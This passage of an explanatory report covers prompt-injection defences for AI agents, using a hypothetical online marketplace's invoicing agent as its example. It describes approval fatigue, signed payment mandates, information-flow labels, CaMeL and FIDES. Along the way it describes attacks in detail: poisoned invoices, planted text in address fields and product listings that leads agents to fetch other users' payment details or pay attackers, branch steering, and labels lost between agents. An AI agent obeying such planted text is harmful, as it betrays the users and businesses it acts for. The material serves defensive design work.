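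Auth0's product asks the user for approval on a separate device, with a specific question such as whether to buy three headphones. It issues a credential for the purchase only after the user says yes, so the agent cannot make the purchase without approval.

But an accurate approval screen can still mislead if the facts behind the request are false. Auth0 repeats an OWASP example in which a finance assistant reads a poisoned supplier invoice and recommends an urgent payment to the attacker's account. The manager approves because the explanation sounds right. Showing the details isn't enough, as with the forged records that Choi and colleagues studied. Ordinary software could compare the account with the one on file and warn the manager that they differ.

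### Habitual approval

People also stop reading approval requests when they see too many. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

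Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a vendor whose bank details are at stake. Still, the decline over a session fits other research. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about agents and files, and in 80 of them users had let the agent act without asking. Some did so to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue, so software shouldn't treat it as a sign that the user wants to give the agent more freedom.

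It therefore makes sense for an agent to ask for approval rarely, and about something worth reading. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that ask the user to approve a plan instead of each step. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans its agent presents, which suggests they read plans more carefully than single commands. Quayside could let the agent read orders and draft invoices without asking, then show the lamp maker one page listing every recipient, item and amount before anything is sent.

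### Signed payment mandates

When an agent spends money, other companies also need to know that the user approved. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses *mandates*, which are signed digital records of what a user has authorised. A checkout mandate shows the merchant that the user authorised the purchase, and a payment mandate shows the payment companies that the user authorised the payment (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, *Beyond the Mandate*, 2026).

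If the user is present, the agent assembles a cart and the merchant signs it. The user then sees the details on a screen that doesn't depend on a language model and approves both mandates. Each mandate contains a code calculated from the signed cart, so the mandate won't work with a different cart. If the user will be away, they approve *open* mandates before the agent assembles a cart. These restrict the agent's authority to the task by setting limits such as permitted payees and a range of amounts. The agent later signs the final mandates, and the merchant and payment companies check them against those limits.

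The signatures show that nobody changed the cart after approval, but not that it contains what the user wanted. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), an early test of prompt injection against AP2, makes this point about the protocol's first version. Aviv and colleagues identified 48 threats to version 0.2, which Google released in April 2026, and used a test system to demonstrate attacks covering the eight most serious.

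*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) measured three attacks by a merchant who controls only the text in product listings. In 90% of attempts, the first made the shopping agent fetch another user's payment details. In 56% of attempts, the second produced a validly signed cart that didn't match what the user had been shown. The third used a false claim about something like stock, without any command, and led the agent to choose a more expensive product 73.3% of the time. These rates are for the small Gemini models that AP2's sample agents use by default. The false claims worked to some extent on all 17 Google models tested, but only 1.2% of the time on one model from another company.

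AP2's documentation calls preventing prompt injection "infeasible", and AP2 relies on limits in mandates to contain the damage. But Louck and colleagues found that the sample agent for users who are present sets no limits, and the software accepts an empty list. The agent also looks up payment details before any mandate exists, so a limit in the mandate couldn't have stopped the first attack.

Louck and colleagues' defence ties each lookup to the user's session and compares every item in the cart with the listing the user saw. These checks blocked the first two attacks with no false alarms. They can't detect the third, because the more expensive product was in the listing, so the defence requires the user to confirm any spending they hadn't authorised. Users who state a budget at the start avoid the extra confirmation.

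Mandates wouldn't have stopped the shipping-address attack, because it involved no payment. They are more relevant to agents that pay suppliers, but limits on the payee and amount aren't always enough. OpenAI's invoice agent could still renew its subscription under a mandate that allowed a large enough payment to the right supplier, unless the mandate also specified what the payment was for.

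## Can text in a record be kept from choosing the agent's actions?

Narrow tools and task-scoped permissions limit the damage after planted text has misled an agent's model. Other designs aim to keep such text from determining the agent's actions, even if the model would follow it. The simplest of these designs only require an operator to count what the agent can do.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against building an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to text an attacker can write, and a way to communicate externally. Quayside's original agent had all three. `read_balance` supplied private data, the address field could contain a stranger's text, and `send_invoice` could send data out. An attacker needs all three to steal data, so removing any one prevents the theft. The redesigned agent can't send invoices, which prevents the theft as long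 as none of its other actions reach an outsider.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) sets a similar limit. In the wording that Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) quotes, an agent should have at most two of these properties within a session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes state or communicates externally.

According to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*, a person should supervise any task that needs all three, for example by approving actions. Meta's rule is broader than Willison's because "changes state" also covers damage to records, such as the customer email addresses that Zenity's planted cases replaced in Salesforce.

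When the agent only lists orders at Quayside, it reads strangers' text and private data but changes nothing, so the platform can withhold the invoice tools. A request to invoice the unpaid orders combines strangers' text and private data with the ability to make changes, so the lamp maker would have to approve the invoices.

Limiting an agent to two of the properties does not guarantee that it is safe, although a diagram on Conffab's page labels any such combination "Safe". Blue41's bank assistant showed a customer a phishing message without changing anything or contacting an outsider. The rule is meant only to avoid the most serious consequences of prompt injection.

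### Withdrawing tools before the agent reads

Software can enforce a limit like Meta's by withdrawing tools when untrusted text arrives. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves when this works. The proof compares an agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and checks but never obeys untrusted text. The agent is *relatively secure* if an attacker can learn nothing from it that they couldn't learn from the reference agent.

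Dongol shows that an agent meets this standard if the software has permanently withdrawn every tool an injected command could call by the time the agent first reads untrusted data. This holds whichever text the model obeys. The computer-checked proof assumes that each obeyed command makes a single call and that secret data doesn't affect when the model obeys.

If Quayside withdrew `send_invoice` only after the agent had read both the orders and the balance, planted text could trigger an invoice between the two reads. Withdrawing it after the agent read the orders but before it read the balance would also be too late if the agent already held private data from an earlier session.

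This restriction doesn't affect a request to list orders. But the agent could no longer invoice the unpaid ones, because it has to read the orders first to find out which are unpaid. Dongol points out that an agent whose software refuses every call also counts as secure, so operators have to test separately whether the agent is still useful.

A person's approval can restore an agent's access to a tool, but the approval must cover the exact contents of the call. In one of Dongol's examples, a user approves a reply to an email, and an injected command uses that approval to send private data before the reply goes out. If the approval covers only the exact reply, the software blocks the injected message. A small leak remains, because an attacker who can time the messages may learn whether the secret and the reply are identical.

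### A label on every value

*Information-flow control* is more selective. It tracks where data came from and restricts what that data may influence. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) label each value with whether it is trusted and who may read it. When software combines two values, the result is untrusted if either of them was, and only people who could read both may read it.

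Quayside's labels might look like this:

| Value | Trusted | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Order number and amount | yes | the lamp maker and that order's buyer |
| Shipping address | no | the lamp maker and that order's buyer |
| Balance and bank account | yes | the lamp maker |

Let *L*(*f*) be the label of everything the model had read when it chose the tool *f*, and let *L*(*a*ₖ) be the label of the call's *k*th argument. Let *P*(*f*, *k*) be the set of labels that the operator accepts for that argument. The call *f*(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) runs only if

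*L*(*f*) is trusted, and *L*(*a*ₖ) ∈ *P*(*f*, *k*) for every *k*

For a tool that sends data out, the operator also requires every recipient to be among the people who may read that data.

Suppose Quayside adds this rule to its original four tools:

1. The lamp maker types "list my recent orders". The model has read only trusted text, so its call to `list_orders` runs.
2. The orders come back, and the planted address enters the context. Anything the model chooses from now on is untrusted.
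3. The model obeys the address and calls `read_balance`. The software refuses, as it would refuse a call to `create_invoice`.
4. The model can still give the lamp maker the list, because an answer isn't a tool call.

If the lamp maker then types "now invoice the unpaid ones", the software blocks that request too, because the address is still in the context. The usual solution is to hide untrusted values from the model that chooses the tools. The model sees a name such as `address_1`, and the software fills in the real address when it displays the list. Because the model never sees the address itself, its choices remain trusted.

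The reader part of the label helps against an attack that task-scoped credentials left open. If the planted order is unpaid, the attacker is supposed to receive an invoice, and the planted text might get the agent to include other buyers' addresses in it. The label doesn't allow the attacker to read those addresses, so the software would block that invoice.

### CaMeL: one model plans and another reads

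In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing an agent's work between two models. CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, turned the idea into a working defence. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) wrote that CaMeL ended two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress".

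CaMeL's *planning model* sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, but no tool results. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. For a request to invoice unpaid orders at Quayside, the program might be:

```
for order in list_orders(limit=10):
    if order.status == "unpaid":
        invoice = create_invoice(order.buyer_email, order.items)
        send_invoice(invoice.number)
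```

An *interpreter*, which is ordinary software, then runs the program and calls the tools. The program has no line that reads the balance, and the planted address in one of the orders can't add one because the program is already written.

Some requests require a model to interpret untrusted text. If the lamp maker asks which orders are going to Scotland, the program can pass each address to a *reading model*, which has no tools and can only return a value. Text planted in an address could make the reading model return the wrong answer for that order, but couldn't make it send anything.

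Separating the models protects the choice of actions but not the data that passes between them. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, explains that the interpreter therefore tags every value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small Python function that returns "allow" or "deny" based on the call and its tags. TechSpot reports that the interpreter can also ask the user to confirm.

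### How CaMeL performs

CaMeL stops nearly all attacks in published tests, but the share of tasks it completes varies widely. *SecureClaw* tested an adapted version on AgentDojo, where none of 629 attacks succeeded. That version completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, measured how much of this cost comes from the policies. They ran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, using two models:

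| | Policies off | Policies on |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks completed, GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Ordinary tasks completed, MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Successful attacks, both models | 5 of 622 | 0 of 588 |

Planning before reading evidently stopped most attacks, since few succeeded even without policies. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call or file that a plan for the user's task wouldn't include. The policies stopped the remaining attacks but nearly halved the number of tasks completed. The attack totals leave out runs that didn't finish.

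Garby and colleagues also describe the two injections that succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation. In one, injected text in a file specified whom the agent should pay, and CaMeL's developers had placed such attacks outside the system's scope. In the other, the agent quoted a hotel review word for word, and AgentDojo's automatic check counted the quotation as a successful attack.

CaMeL reduces task completion less for more capable models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL without policies in systems where one agent delegates work to others. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. In a version of AgentDojo with several agents, it lowered the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%.

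GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in that test without CaMeL, so adding CaMeL would have made the agent less useful with no measured gain in security. The comparison is unfair to CaMeL, though, because the test used a fixed set of attacks. A new wording might work against GPT-5.5 alone, but with CaMeL it couldn't add a step to the program that the planning model had already written.

### FIDES hides only what it must

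FIDES, a Microsoft system by Costa and colleagues, keeps the ordinary loop in which a model chooses one step at a time. It hides a tool result from the model only if the result would make the context less trusted. At Quayside, the model would see the order numbers and amounts, with variable names in place of the addresses.

FIDES can also ask a separate model that has no tools about a hidden value and restrict the form of the answer. A yes or no answer based on untrusted text carries only one bit of information, so an operator may let it influence the agent's next step. FIDES treats free text more strictly because it could contain a new command.

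Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Injections succeeded 152 times against a basic agent without policies, 21 times against FIDES with its policies off, and never against FIDES with its policies on. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks completed.

| Setting | Basic agent, no policies | Basic agent, with policies | FIDES, with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
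| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding values restored some of the usefulness lost because of the policies, except in travel, where the policies allowed many tools to run even after the agent had read untrusted text. GPT-4o also made mistakes with the hidden values. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

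A weakness of the security result is that Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A real operator has no list of the attacks it will face and could easily overlook a field, such as the buyer's name.

### Simpler patterns for a narrower agent

An agent with a few fixed jobs may not need a system as elaborate as CaMeL. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. Each pattern would suit some part of Quayside's work.

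| Pattern | How Quayside could use it | What planted text could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks a fixed action, such as "show recent orders", and never sees the result | Nothing through the model |
| Plan then execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before reading any orders | Change the values in those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model checks each order and returns only yes or no | Falsify the answer for its own order |
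| Dual LLM | The planning model handles addresses by name, and a model without tools reads them | Falsify what the reading model returns |
| Code then execute | The planning model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Change the values the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the vendor's wording before the model writes up the result | Influence that write-up, since the pattern targets text the user typed |

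Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate map-reduce with an agent that searches files for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. In a simple design, instructions in a malicious file could cause the agent to send other files to an attacker. If a separate model examines each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice, an attacker can at most get the malicious file included in the email, which they could also do by submitting a real invoice.

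They recommend combining patterns, and think it unlikely that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees.

### When the document has to choose the next step

Sometimes the user wants the document to influence what the agent does. If the lamp maker says "pay the bill my supplier just sent", the bill has to provide the amount and perhaps the account. A rule that accepts only trusted values for these would block the payment.

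Costa and colleagues found that the correct steps depend on what the agent reads in 43.8% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 42.9% of its messaging tasks, compared with 5% of its office tasks. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. This helps explain why strict rules hinder agents more in banking and messaging than in office work.

One of CaMeL's failures in Garby and colleagues' tests shows what can happen without policies. A user asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. The planning model couldn't see the file, so it wrote a program with a branch for each available tool, and the file's contents determined which branch ran. An attacker could then use the file to call any of those tools.

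Garby and colleagues' agent, Randori, handles these tasks through *endorsement*. The planning model writes its program before seeing any outside data, and in that program it can declare that a particular untrusted value may go to a sensitive tool. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of 48 banking runs, about as many as CaMeL without policies. Across three models, attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment based on a file whose contents the attacker had replaced.

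Removing endorsement blocked that attack, but with one model, Qwen3.7-plus, it also reduced completed runs from 36 to 30. Labels can't distinguish the genuine bill from the false one, because both come from the same untrusted source. Quayside would need information from another source, such as the supplier's account number on file.

Plans also fail when something unexpected happens. Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute most of CaMeL's unfinished tasks to having to commit to a plan before seeing any data. In some cases, a helper agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby ones, and the program continued without detecting the mismatch. *AgentDyn* (2026) compared five defences on AgentDojo and on a new set of tasks that change as the agent works. All the defences built on GPT-4o completed far fewer of the new tasks than GPT-4o alone.

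### False values inside a permitted plan

Even when the program is fixed, an attacker can use a false value to choose which of its planned steps run, an attack called *branch steering*. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the two-model design to agents that operate a computer screen and finds that these attacks remain possible even with additional defences. With larger commercial models, the adapted agents kept up to 57% of their performance.

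Suppose a Quayside program uses the reading model to check whether each buyer has requested a cancellation, and cancels the order if the answer is yes. Text in one order could produce a false yes for that order, and the program would cancel it. This would do much less damage than a stolen bank account, but the program would be making a call it was written to make.

Reading facts directly from the database avoids some of this. In the invoicing program above, `order.status` comes from Quayside's own record. A buyer who types a fake paid order into the address field doesn't create another order, because the interpreter treats the whole field as one address. The forged records that Choi and colleagues tested depend on a model deciding where each record ends.

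### Where labels get lost

A label protects a value only while the software tracks it. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. Planted text in the applicant database reached the coordinating agent as untrusted data. That agent put the summary into its instruction to a messaging agent. The messaging agent's planning model treated the instruction as a trusted request and also emailed the data to an outsider.

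Every attack that succeeded against CaMeL in their larger test worked this way. Their remedy gives each agent separate inputs for instructions and data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. No attack succeeded with this change, but the completion rate on the maintenance tasks fell by a further 3.2 percentage points. A system like FinBot's orchestrator, which passes tasks and context to five other agents, would need this change.

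Labels can also get lost within a single agent. Garby and colleagues found that inserting an untrusted value into a longer piece of text could make CaMeL treat the value as trusted. An item name that included a buyer's address might then pass a rule meant to block untrusted text.

CaMeL also has a subtler gap. It updates a variable's label only when the program changes the variable, but an unchanged variable can also reveal a secret. Suppose a program changes `rich` from true to false if the balance is low. If `rich` is still true afterward, the balance must be high. An outsider who can only plant text would probably struggle to exploit this, because the planning model writes the program without seeing that text.

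*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes some of the difficulty to Python, whose flexibility makes programs hard to analyse in advance, and recommends a language designed for security. Garby and colleagues built one and verified its guarantees with a proof checker. Such proofs still depend on the operator attaching the right labels.

### What the operator has to trust and write

CaMeL and FIDES both treat tool descriptions as trusted. If Quayside's invoicing provider changed a description to supply a different recipient, as in Dai and colleagues' attack, the planning model could write the wrong recipient into its program, and the interpreter would treat that recipient as trusted. Dongol's proof doesn't cover poisoned tools either. Quayside would still have to review changes to tool descriptions.

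These systems also trust the user, so Quayside still needs its ownership checks to stop dishonest vendors. Costa and colleagues treat answers to the user as harmless by default, so their standard policies wouldn't catch a phishing message like the one in Blue41's demonstration. They note that an operator can also check answers.

Someone has to write the labels and policies. A list of who can write to each field, like the one for Quayside's agent, is a good start, but the operator also has to decide who may read each value and what each argument may accept. CaMeL needs more detailed tool descriptions as well, because its planning model writes code to handle tool results before seeing them. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add the exact format of every tool's output to those descriptions.

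This is manageable with only four tools, and Quayside can avoid most of it when a vendor just wants a list of orders. If the model only selects "show recent orders" and the website displays the orders, no model reads the address.
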